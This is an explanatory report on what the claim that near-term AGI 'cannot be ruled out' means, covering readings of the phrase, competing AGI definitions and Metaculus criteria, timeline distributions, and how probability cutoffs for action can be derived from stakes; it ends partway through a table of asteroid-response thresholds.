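# What it means to say near-term AGI cannot be ruled out: probability cutoffs, ranges and updating

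## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, though authors differ on the exact threshold. People who build AI systems, and people who advise governments about them, often say that AGI within a few years "cannot be ruled out". The statement is careful in that it commits the speaker to very little, but exactly how little depends on which of four claims the speaker is making.

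A speaker may mean that no law of nature prevents AGI from arriving soon, which this report calls the physical reading. Human brains are made of ordinary matter and do general intellectual work, so a sceptic can accept this and remain just as confident that AGI will not arrive soon.

On the knowledge reading, the speaker means that nothing they know rules out near-term AGI. The less they know, the more easily this is true, so even someone who has never thought about AI can say it truthfully.

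On the cutoff reading, the claim means that the probability of AGI by some date is above a cutoff, below which the speaker would call an event "ruled out". On the action reading, it means that the probability is high enough to act on, whether by funding research, passing a law or changing career. The claim can be true on one reading and false on the other, because the case for acting depends on what is at stake and how burdensome the precaution is. For example, a homeowner may say that the house won't burn down this year, yet still insure it against an annual chance of fire well under 1 percent.

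### Two people who agree, a hundredfold apart

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone asks Anna and Ben whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. The period a forecast covers is its horizon, here five years. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Anna's credence is 0.2 percent and Ben's is 20 percent. Neither knows of any fact that excludes AGI by then, so on the knowledge reading both can sincerely say that they cannot rule it out. They will appear to agree, even though Ben's credence is a hundred times Anna's. On the cutoff reading, if both use a cutoff of 1 percent, Anna rules AGI out and Ben does not.

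The gap looks a little different in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Ben's 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and Anna's 0.2 percent is odds of 1 to 499.

A credence means little without a time horizon. If the chance of AGI were the same in every year until it arrived, Ben's 20 percent over five years would grow to 36 percent over ten. A forecaster can state both by giving a percentile date, the date by which they think the event has a given chance of happening. Ben's 20 percent date is the end of 2031. If his 50 percent date, or median, were 2045, he could consistently say that AGI will probably not arrive for well over a decade and that he takes the possibility of AGI in the next five years seriously. People who say that they cannot rule out AGI soon are talking about their early percentile dates, and their medians may be much later.

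### Brockman and Sutskever in 2018

A prominent early use of the phrase came from OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2018 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, gave a talk titled "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" He answered the question at a joint hearing of two US House subcommittees on 26 June 2018. The transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

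Brockman told the subcommittees that AI systems depend on data, computing power and algorithms. The computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012, a trend also cited in the abstract for one of Brockman's keynotes (O'Reilly, 2018), and Brockman expected the growth to last another five years. OpenAI did not know whether that much computation, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, but Brockman said that given the pace of progress "we can't confidently rule it out".

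Brockman argued that more computation might be sufficient for AGI, that nobody knew whether it was, and that AGI might therefore come soon. This establishes the knowledge reading. The cutoff reading would also require him to say how likely it was that more computation would be enough, and he did not. When Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why his view differed from that of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, Brockman said explicitly that he was not predicting AGI soon. For the next five years, he said, "we're in a fog". He had used the same image in an interview published the day before, VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). When asked there how far away human-level intelligence was, he replied that the question wasn't framed quite right, and gave neither a date nor a probability.

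Brockman's written statement to the hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is a little stronger. It raises the same question about computing power and concludes that it "seems unwise to be too confident in either direction". Anna could have said "we can't rule it out" herself, but her 0.2 percent is very confident in one direction, so this sentence looks like a criticism of her. It is hard to be sure, because Brockman didn't put a number on "too confident" either. He gave no forecast of his own, but his main recommendation to Congress was to start measuring progress in the field so that policy could rest on forecasts instead of intuition.

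The witnesses may not have disagreed. Tim Persons, the GAO's chief scientist, testified that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". Lipinski took this to be a different view from Brockman's, and the two statements plainly differed in temperament. Yet a person who gave AGI a 5 percent chance within five years and a 30 percent chance within twenty could honestly have made either one. The chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, did make a claim incompatible with Brockman's testimony when she opened the hearing by saying flatly that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems".

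The five years ended in June 2023 without AGI by OpenAI's definition. That outcome is almost no evidence about whether Brockman was right, because it would have been likely with either a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of AGI.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, went further that November in a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he said that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that people should treat near-term AGI as "a serious possibility". His evidence was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had repeatedly overcome limits that people thought it could not. Error rates on a standard image-classification test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016, machine translation had improved sharply, and AI systems were beating professional players at Go and at the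 video game Dota 2.

The word "serious" makes the claim stronger than the knowledge reading, since a possibility can be open without being serious. It suggests the cutoff reading, and probably the action reading as well, because Sutskever went on to urge the AI community to start identifying and preventing the risks of AGI. Synced's report includes no probability or date from him. In an interview from about the same period, Voices in AI's *Episode 85* (2019), he said that computers would eventually be as smart as humans or smarter in every way, and that this would take some number of years, perhaps tens of years, but "it's unknown".

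The only probability in Synced's article comes from the philosopher Vincent Müller, who remarks that if the stakes of a malicious AGI are high enough, "even a fairly small possibility (say, 3%)" is sufficient reason to do the research. He is putting a number on the action reading, not making a forecast, so the real chance could be above or below 3 percent. The article also reports that Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own. His objection lowers the probability of AGI soon, by an amount that depends on how fast researchers might find the missing pieces. Someone could accept it in full and still put the probability above or below 3 percent.

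### Ord's version in 2026

Eight years later, the philosopher Toby Ord used the phrase when a reader asked him how to describe AI timelines honestly to friends who aren't good at statistics. Ord suggested telling them that the leading forecasters "can't rule out it happening before 2030" and think it will probably come before 2040. He was referring to transformative AI, which is close to AGI but not quite the same. It is loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

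Nobody uses "probably" for a chance below 50 percent, but the other part of the suggestion, "can't rule out", has no agreed minimum. Ord had given transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within about three years, a 50 percent chance by 2038 and a 90 percent chance within about a century, which puts his estimate for before 2030 a little above 10 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters Ord discussed, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So in Ord's sentence "can't rule out" covers chances from about one in ten to not far short of one in two. A listener who took it to mean one in a thousand would underestimate the chance by a factor of a hundred or more.

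### What philosophers say about "might"

Philosophers have argued for decades about what people assert when they say that something might be so, or is possible for all they know. This is called epistemic possibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains as what some body of information leaves open, as opposed to what the laws of nature permit. Something can be possible in either sense without being possible in the other. An unsettled mathematical conjecture might be true and might be false, although one of those is strictly impossible. Similarly, AGI by 2031 could be physically impossible for a reason nobody has discovered and still be possible for all we know.

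It is harder to say whose information counts. It could be the speaker's, the speaker's and the audience's together, or that of a relevant community such as the scientists in a field. It may even include information that nobody yet has. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives the example of a salvage ship's mate who misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful look at the log would have shown that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate said something false. If that is right, a speaker who says "we can't rule out AGI by 2031" also says something false if an easy check they skipped would have excluded it. What the claim means also depends on who makes it. A researcher who has seen a laboratory's unpublished results may be able to exclude things that the public can't, or may no longer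 be justified in excluding them.

One proposal in the encyclopedia's survey is that a claim is possible, and so not ruled out, unless something you know entails that it is false. This standard rules out very little, because evidence about the world hardly ever strictly entails anything. Under it, a person could truly say "given my evidence, I might be standing on the moon right now", and nobody could rule out AGI next Tuesday. A rival proposal is that a claim is possible when its probability, given what you know, is at least *x*, a threshold between 0 and 1. This is the cutoff reading, and *x* has no fixed value.

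Deniz Rudin's *Deriving a Variable-Strength Might* sorts theories of "might" along similar lines. On weak theories, "it might happen" tells the listener only that the thing is not impossible. On strong theories, it can convey more, such as that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously, or that its likelihood is above a threshold set by the context. Brockman's "we can't rule it out" fits a weak theory, while Sutskever's "serious possibility" states explicitly what "might" can convey on a strong one. Neither kind of theory specifies a numerical probability.

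Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, hold that nearly everything is epistemically possible in the strict sense, which is why it is odd to say so. People don't bother to mention that they might be standing on the moon, for example. When an expert does mention a possibility, listeners therefore infer that the expert has some particular reason to take it seriously, and this is why a statement as weak as "near-term AGI cannot be ruled out" alarms them. An expert can assert the knowledge reading, leave the audience with the action reading, and return to the knowledge reading when a critic asks for evidence. This need not be dishonest, since the expert may not have noticed that there are two claims.

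Huemer (2007), in *Epistemic possibility*, holds that you rule a claim out when you have enough justification to dismiss it and treat the question as settled. On his account, people use judgements of possibility to pick out which claims deserve further inquiry. How much justification is enough depends on the context. Anna might reasonably dismiss AGI by 2031 over dinner but decline to dismiss it in front of a legislature, even though her credence is 0.2 percent both times.

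Kimpton-Nye's *The Possibility Bias is not Justified* describes a habit among philosophers of accepting claims of possibility without argument while demanding a substantial argument for any claim of impossibility, and finds no good reason for the asymmetry. The paper concerns what could have been the case, not what may turn out to be, so it bears on forecasts only by analogy. But the same habit is easy to recognise in arguments about AGI, where "You can't rule it out" usually passes without challenge and the person who thinks AGI soon is very unlikely is expected to prove it. If the asymmetry is as unjustified here as the paper finds it in metaphysics, Ben needs an argument for his 20 percent just as Anna needs one for her 0.2.

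## Fixing the event and the date

Anna's 0.2 percent and Ben's 20 percent differ by a factor of a hundred, but the two may mean different things by AGI, and nobody has yet asked them. Anna may be thinking of a machine that could have come up with general relativity, and Ben of one that could do 90 percent of office jobs. In that case both could be right, and neither would need to change their number on hearing the other's. "AGI soon" can't have a probability until someone specifies a test for whether AGI has happened and a date by which it must happen.

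*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) sorts the definitions of AGI in use into eight families, from AI that does most economically valuable work to AI that automates its own development. It also separates three events that people often treat as one: a capable system exists inside the company that built it, people use it widely, and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into gains across whole sectors, though software can spread much faster. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

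A shared definition would show how much of the gap between Anna and Ben is real disagreement rather than a difference in definitions. It would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more probable than the other, which gives a simple check on forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 15 percent chance to AI that can do 99 percent of remote jobs by 2031 must give at least 15 percent to AI that can do 90 percent of them by then. Most of the definitions in use don't nest like this, so there is no fixed rule for converting a forecast of one into a forecast of another.

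### The two Metaculus questions

The forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can enter predictions, has two long-running questions with unusually concrete tests. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, now goes by the name "weakly general AI". It requires a single unified system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

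- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on a Winograd test, which consists of sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
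- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

The harder question concerns "general AI", and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test using text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average at least 90 percent on a large set of questions from many fields, and pass a programming test.

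A system could meet either list without being general. Suppose a developer takes one large language model and trains it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus requires a "unified" system, to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, and explains that the system should be able, for example, to talk through its reasoning on an SAT problem. The retrained model would meet this requirement, since a single network does every task and can talk about what it does. Yet it might be no better than before at anything outside the list. The harder question has the same weakness. The creator of a very small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worries that a rigid model that cannot develop new capabilities for itself might still count. Traders there have put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 percent.

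The criteria can also exclude a system that most people would call general. AI that could do all knowledge work but couldn't steer a robot arm would fail the harder question. An AI might also fail it by politely refusing something its developer had trained it to refuse, which would reveal in the Turing test that it was an AI. The SAT criterion may exclude capable systems for an irrelevant reason, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

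These are real defects, but two people who bet on a Metaculus question can eventually find out who won. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, when their median forecasts were September 2027 for the easier one and November 2030 for the harder one.

### Jobs, or effects on the world

Another approach is to define AGI by the work it could do. In 2023 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave their probabilities for when AI systems would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. Because the definition covers only remote jobs, the forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics. The systems need only be able to replace the jobs, so the definition can be met before employers have replaced anyone.

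Ord objects that this definition makes the forecast depend on the last 1 percent of remote jobs. Perhaps 1 percent of these jobs exist because the law requires a person to be responsible, or because clients want to deal with a human. Whether AI could "replace" those workers greatly affects the forecast date but very little else.

In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets the bar at AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which leaves more room for such exceptions. He gives this a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He forecasts the use of such AI separately, and thinks there is about an even chance that more than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them. A minister planning for unemployment needs the date of use, while a laboratory planning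 its security needs the date of capability.

Ord's own threshold, transformative AI, concerns what the system could do to the world, including taking it over. One reader objected that this is no clearer than AGI, and that people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord accepted that the terms were vague but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the date by which work on making AI safe must be finished. A forecast about remote jobs is easier to check, but he would then also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. Both have a point, since I would not expect one definition to work equally well for a bet, which outsiders must be able to check, and for a plan, which has to track what the planner is worried about.

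### Bars that some people think AI has already passed

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets one of the highest bars for AGI. At Davos in January 2026 he defined it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, and stressed the "all". It would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of Einstein's, create a new genre of art, and match the physical skill of elite athletes. He thought this was 5 to 10 years away. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts this with a talk at Stanford a few months later, where Hassabis put AGI at "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus, who shares the January definition, sides with the slower forecast. Hassabis may have changed his estimate, or he may have had a lower bar in mind at Stanford. We can't tell which, because the Stanford remark, as Marcus quotes it, doesn't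 include a definition.

At the other extreme, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, that current large language models already qualify. As Erika Johnson summarises their reasoning for the University of California, no individual human is perfect, has mastered every field or makes revolutionary discoveries on demand, so it is unfair to require these things of a machine. They describe three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and breakthroughs that few humans ever achieve. They say the best models have reached the first two, and that this is as much as we ask of people.

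Their critics deny that the evidence shows generality at all. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions, does not entail general intelligence. Researchers also disagree about how much a serious gap should count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which sounds close to the bar in *Nature*. But it scores a system across ten areas of cognition, so a weakness in one lowers the total. The paper gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, only 57 percent and reported a critical weakness in long-term memory.

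Some people date AGI's arrival earlier still. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality and level of intelligence to be separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. This would mean AGI arrived with those models, before the question of ruling it out by 2031 came up.

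Greg Brockman testified in 2018 that OpenAI couldn't confidently rule out near-term AGI. In September 2026 he said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisation that runs the test cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

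The AGI Society also raises the question of what counts as one system. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof that OpenAI published that month on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI then used Astra to put the proof into a form a computer can check. Someone who credits Astra with the proof is describing OpenAI's models as a group. What the group can do may matter for a forecast of AI's effects, but it wouldn't satisfy Metaculus's requirement of a single system.

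By late 2026, a number of informed people think AI has passed the *Nature* bar for AGI, and some executives think it has passed a bar they haven't described. Ord's own bar is a little higher than the *Nature* one, but he agrees that the matter is debatable. A commenter in *Quick polls on AI timelines* gives AGI much less than a 0.01 percent chance by 2035. The commenter specifies that this estimate uses their own definition, because some people already call o3, an older OpenAI model, AGI. Published probabilities for "AGI by 2035" therefore run from almost zero to one, and nobody can say how much of that range is disagreement about AI until the definitions match.

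### Two distributions

Even with the event fixed, a forecaster has a different probability for every date, and these probabilities make up a timeline distribution. The following table gives Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, as Ord reports it, and Ord's own from the same period. The two distributions concern different events, so only part of the difference between the columns is disagreement.

| Chance that it has arrived | Kokotajlo: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ord: transformative AI |
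|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2027 | about 2029 |
| About 20 percent | not given | about 2031 |
| 27 percent | 2028 | not given |
| 50 percent | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90 percent | after 2050 | about a century away |

The years between the 10 and 90 percent dates form an 80 percent interval. Kokotajlo's interval covers more than two decades, although he is known for expecting AGI very soon. He gives a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it.

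Kokotajlo gives a 27 percent probability that expert-level AI will arrive by the end of 2028. He can therefore say that its arrival by then cannot be ruled out, using any cutoff below about one in four. He can also say that it probably won't arrive by then, since he gives that a 73 percent chance. A journalist could accurately report either statement, and the two reports would seem to describe different forecasts.

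The second statement, "probably not soon", stops being true when the horizon is long enough. Ord splits Kokotajlo's probability across US presidential terms: 28 percent in the current one, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. The first two add up to 63 percent, so Kokotajlo thinks expert-level AI will probably arrive by January 2033. Ord can say "probably not" over a much longer period, because he gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance within five years and doesn't reach 50 percent until 2038. Both men can say "cannot be ruled out soon" and "probably not soon" together if "soon" means up to about 2029 for Kokotajlo and up to the late 2030s for Ord.

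These figures illustrate the shape of a distribution and are no longer current. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had moved to earlier dates. He also notes that people discussing timelines often mean different milestones, and that careful people say which one they mean.

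### Mode, median and mean

Someone who says "my timeline is four years" has reduced a probability distribution to one number, and there are at least three ways to do it. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of having arrived. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities.

Timeline distributions usually peak early and then trail off over many decades, so the mode comes before the median. Kokotajlo's mode is 2028 and his median is 2030. A forecaster who gives the mode therefore names a year by which they think the event probably won't have happened.

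Stories about the future tend to date events too early for a similar reason. A writer who picks the most likely next step at every stage leaves out delays that are each unlikely, even though at least one delay is likely. *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, placed AGI in an earlier year than his median at the time. The term "modal scenario" can also mislead. Alexander uses it for a story in which AGI arrives in 2031, but he puts a quarter of his probability before the end of 2027 and only another quarter in the seven years after that. Unless an improbably large share of that second quarter falls in 2031, 2031 is not his most likely year, and the story is better read as a typical case.

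The mean causes more trouble. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that AGI arrives in 4 years, 30 percent that it arrives in 20 and 10 percent that it arrives in 100. The median is 4 years. The mean is

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.4 years,

and more than half of that comes from the last tenth of the probability. If the last date were 1,000 years away instead of 100, the mean would jump to 108.4 years and the median would stay at 4.

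Now suppose that in this last tenth of cases AGI never arrives, perhaps because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban. As the LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains, the mean is then no longer an ordinary number. If "never" counts as an infinite wait, even a tiny probability of it makes the mean infinite. If "never" has no arrival time, the mean is undefined.

One remedy is the conditional mean, which averages only the cases where AGI does arrive. In the example, it is (0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 20) ÷ 0.9, or about 9.3 years. But this number can be badly misleading because it can fall even when AGI becomes less likely. Moving the last tenth of the probability from "in 100 years" to "never" lowered it from 18.4 years to 9.3. The median avoids this problem and remains a definite date as long as the chance of "never" is below one half. The post's author guesses that most people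 who state a timeline mean the median.

When someone says that near-term AGI cannot be ruled out, the number to ask for is the probability of AGI by an early date, not any of the three. A forecaster may be able to give that probability without knowing any of them. The commenter who put AGI by 2035 below 0.01 percent also said they had no idea how to choose a median year.

### What a usable claim specifies

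A claim that AGI by some date can or cannot be ruled out should specify:

- what the system must be able to do, how much of it, and compared with whom, since a typical worker and the best expert in the world are very different standards;
- whether the event is that the capability exists, that people use it widely or that it has changed the economy;
- whether one system must do everything, and whether an unreleased system counts;
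- what evidence would settle the matter, and who decides if people disagree;
- the last day that counts, because "by 2027" can mean before the year starts or before it ends;
- any conditions, such as Alexander's assumption that there is no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research;
- the probability by that day, and, if the speaker also gives a single year, whether it is a mode, a median or a conditional mean.

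Ben might then say, "There is a 20 percent chance that by 31 December 2031 a developer will have publicly demonstrated a single AI system able to do 90 percent of the knowledge-work jobs that existed in 2026, as judged by a panel we both accept. I have allowed for the chance that a war or a pause prevents it." Anna can now say whether her 0.2 percent was an estimate for the same claim.

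## Choosing the probability below which AGI counts as ruled out

Suppose Anna and Ben both use Ben's wording, so they are forecasting the same event by the same date. Anna still estimates 0.2 percent, and Ben 20 percent. Whether AGI by the end of 2031 is "ruled out" now depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 percent, only Anna rules it out. With 0.1 percent neither does, and with 25 percent both do. Writers have proposed cutoffs from 10 percent down to one in two quadrillion. The range is so wide partly because some were asking when a danger deserves attention, and others when a sane person may forget about it.

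### Proposals of 1, 5 and 10 percent

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, addresses people who think that AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. His argument concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses humans, and runs as follows:

1. It is only a matter of time before humanity develops ASI. Nothing prevents it in principle, and we shouldn't assume that politics or society will. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it comes within five years.
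2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive ASI.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a credible danger that humanity will gradually lose power to it.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, which call for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions. A 1 percent chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to make a risk credible.

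He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

In the first premise, 1 percent is an estimate of the chance of ASI, or at least a lower bound on that estimate. In the fourth, it is a cutoff. A critic can accept either without the other. For example, an AI researcher who comments as fergusq replied that the chance of ASI in any given decade is far below 1 percent, which disputes the estimate but not the cutoff. Someone who accepts the estimate for ASI must give AGI at least the same probability, since a system that far surpasses humans can also do what humans do.

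Chappell doesn't argue for 1 percent over, say, half a percent, but he says that a 1 percent chance "easily" qualifies, so his real cutoff is presumably lower. His earlier essay *X-Risk Agnosticism* suggests that society should put some resources into global catastrophic risks unless it can rule out disaster with extreme confidence, perhaps to below one in a million. As an analogy, he trusts that any given nuclear reactor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but still wants it to have safety engineers. The two cutoffs are compatible because the 1 percent figure is for urgent action and the one-in-a-million figure is for spending some resources.

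If the cutoff is low, people can keep a claim from being ruled out just by picking a probability above it. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to defending a bold claim by giving it "just" a 1 percent chance and then appealing to its enormous stakes. He points out that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes, such as a future in which somebody ties everyone up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most bold claims about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must be very improbable, and anyone who gives one of them a 1 percent chance has to argue for that number. Chappell replies that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default.

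Thorstad's main target is the claim that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for a million years or more. "AGI within a decade" is a far less specific claim, and some of the world's largest companies are trying to make it true, so I doubt that its probability is negligible. But he is right that setting a cutoff of 1 percent does not show that the estimate is above it.

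In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, Turchin proposes a cutoff of 5 percent. Someone responsible for a bridge, he says, needs to know the earliest time at which it could collapse, not the median time. If safety work is ready only by the median date for AGI, it will be too late in half of all cases. So he plans around the date by which the cumulative probability of AGI reaches 5 percent. One survey of AI researchers implied a probability of about 1.25 percent a year, which would put that date four years away. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 called the likelihood of transformative AI within 20 years "nontrivial" and estimated it as at least 10 percent with moderate robustness and at least 1 percent with high robustness. Giving both figures shows how far the estimate might fall under criticism.

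Greg Colbourn, who calls for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, prefers a cutoff of 10 percent. He wants the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving to replace the median as the headline figure, and to serve as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. At the start of 2026 he read an aggregate of public forecasts as giving a 10 percent chance of AGI within that year, though he allowed that the date might be 2027. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argues that humanity would do a lot more about a 10 percent chance of aliens landing this year than it is doing about AI.

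Comparing 10 percent dates instead of medians can also make forecasters seem to disagree less. Kokotajlo's and Ord's early-2026 medians, which were for slightly different events, were eight years apart, but their 10 percent dates were only about two years apart. The 10 percent dates matter more to anyone who has to be ready early.

Still, 10 percent is no less arbitrary than 50. A government that finishes its preparations exactly on the 10 percent date accepts a one in ten chance of being too late. That is a high risk if the danger is extinction, as Colbourn thinks it is, so by his own reasoning an earlier percentile might be better. But a much earlier percentile may not work as a deadline, because the 1 percent date may already have passed.

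### Deriving a cutoff from the stakes

None of these writers calculates a cutoff, but there is a standard way to do it. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives by the chosen date, *C* the cost of a precaution and *B* its benefit if AGI does arrive. The precaution costs *C* whatever happens and pays *B* only if AGI arrives, so its expected benefit is *pB*. It is worth taking when

*pB* > *C*, or in other words when *p* > *C* / *B*.

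Weather forecasters call this ratio the cost-loss ratio and use it to decide, for instance, whether the chance of rain justifies hiring a tent for a picnic.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI might cause a loss of 100 trillion dollars if it arrives, and that a safety programme would cut the chance of that loss by one percentage point. If AGI arrives, the programme's expected benefit is 1 percent of 100 trillion dollars, or 1 trillion. If the programme costs 10 billion dollars, the cutoff is 10 billion ÷ 1 trillion, or 1 percent. If it costs 100 billion, the cutoff is 10 percent. Ben, at 20 percent, should support it at either price. Anna, at 0.2 percent, should oppose it at both prices but support an equally effective one that costs less than 2 billion dollars. She can therefore say that she rules out AGI by 2031 for the purpose of a 10 billion dollar programme but not a 1 billion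 dollar one.

The weak point is *B*, because nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the danger from a system that doesn't exist yet. People could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. If the programme cuts the chance of the loss by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the cutoff for the 10 billion dollar version rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

A *Summary* of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, includes a guess that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing human extinction within a century. It also assumes that 1 billion dollars of safety spending would remove a hundredth of that chance, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The money is then well spent if we would count extinction as a loss of more than 100 trillion dollars (1 billion divided by 1 in 100,000), as almost everyone would.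 That is roughly what the world produces in a year. The 0.1 percent already includes the chance of AGI, so the calculation doesn't list it separately.

Doctors also use the phrase "rule out", and they have worked out a cutoff in much the same way. According to *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, chest pain accounts for more than six million visits to US emergency departments each year, and as few as 10 percent of these patients have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Further tests catch some cases that a doctor would otherwise miss, but false positives lead to more investigation, which can itself do harm. The test threshold is the probability of disease below which testing does patients more harm, on average, than not testing. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* puts it at 2.0 percent for acute coronary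 syndrome.

Many doctors don't accept this figure in practice. No guideline sets how many cases an emergency department may miss, and in surveys a large majority of emergency physicians want to miss fewer than 1 percent. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* reports an estimate that aiming for less than 2 percent may do more harm than good. Doctors probably aim lower because they will hear about a patient they sent home with a heart attack, while the harm from needless tests is spread over many patients and is hard to trace. I expect incentives to bias the choice of cutoff for AGI too. An official who would be blamed for missing it will want a lower cutoff than the stakes support, and a company that has to pay for the precautions will want a higher one.

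### Do 1 percent and 10 percent call for different actions?

In late 2018, an essay on an effective altruism forum argued against giving AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance at no more than 1 to 2 percent. One commenter asked what practical difference this made, and whether we should ignore a 1 percent chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth but go all out to prevent a 10 percent one. If we would do the same thing in both cases, the commenter said, the difference between the estimates is "rather meaningless".

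Another participant answered that the same question could be asked about 0.01 and 0.1 percent, or about 50 and 90. They argued that the probability clearly matters at the extremes, so there is no reason to think it stops mattering between 1 and 10. They added that AI competes with other dangers for attention. If AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and pandemics have a 10 percent chance, more effort should go to pandemics, and vice versa. The questioner still wanted one specific example of what people would do at 10 percent but not at 1, and said they knew of no public strategy for AGI within ten years at any probability.

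For asteroids, such a strategy exists. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies coordinate, set out three rules in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

| Chance of impact above | Impact expected within | Object larger than | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
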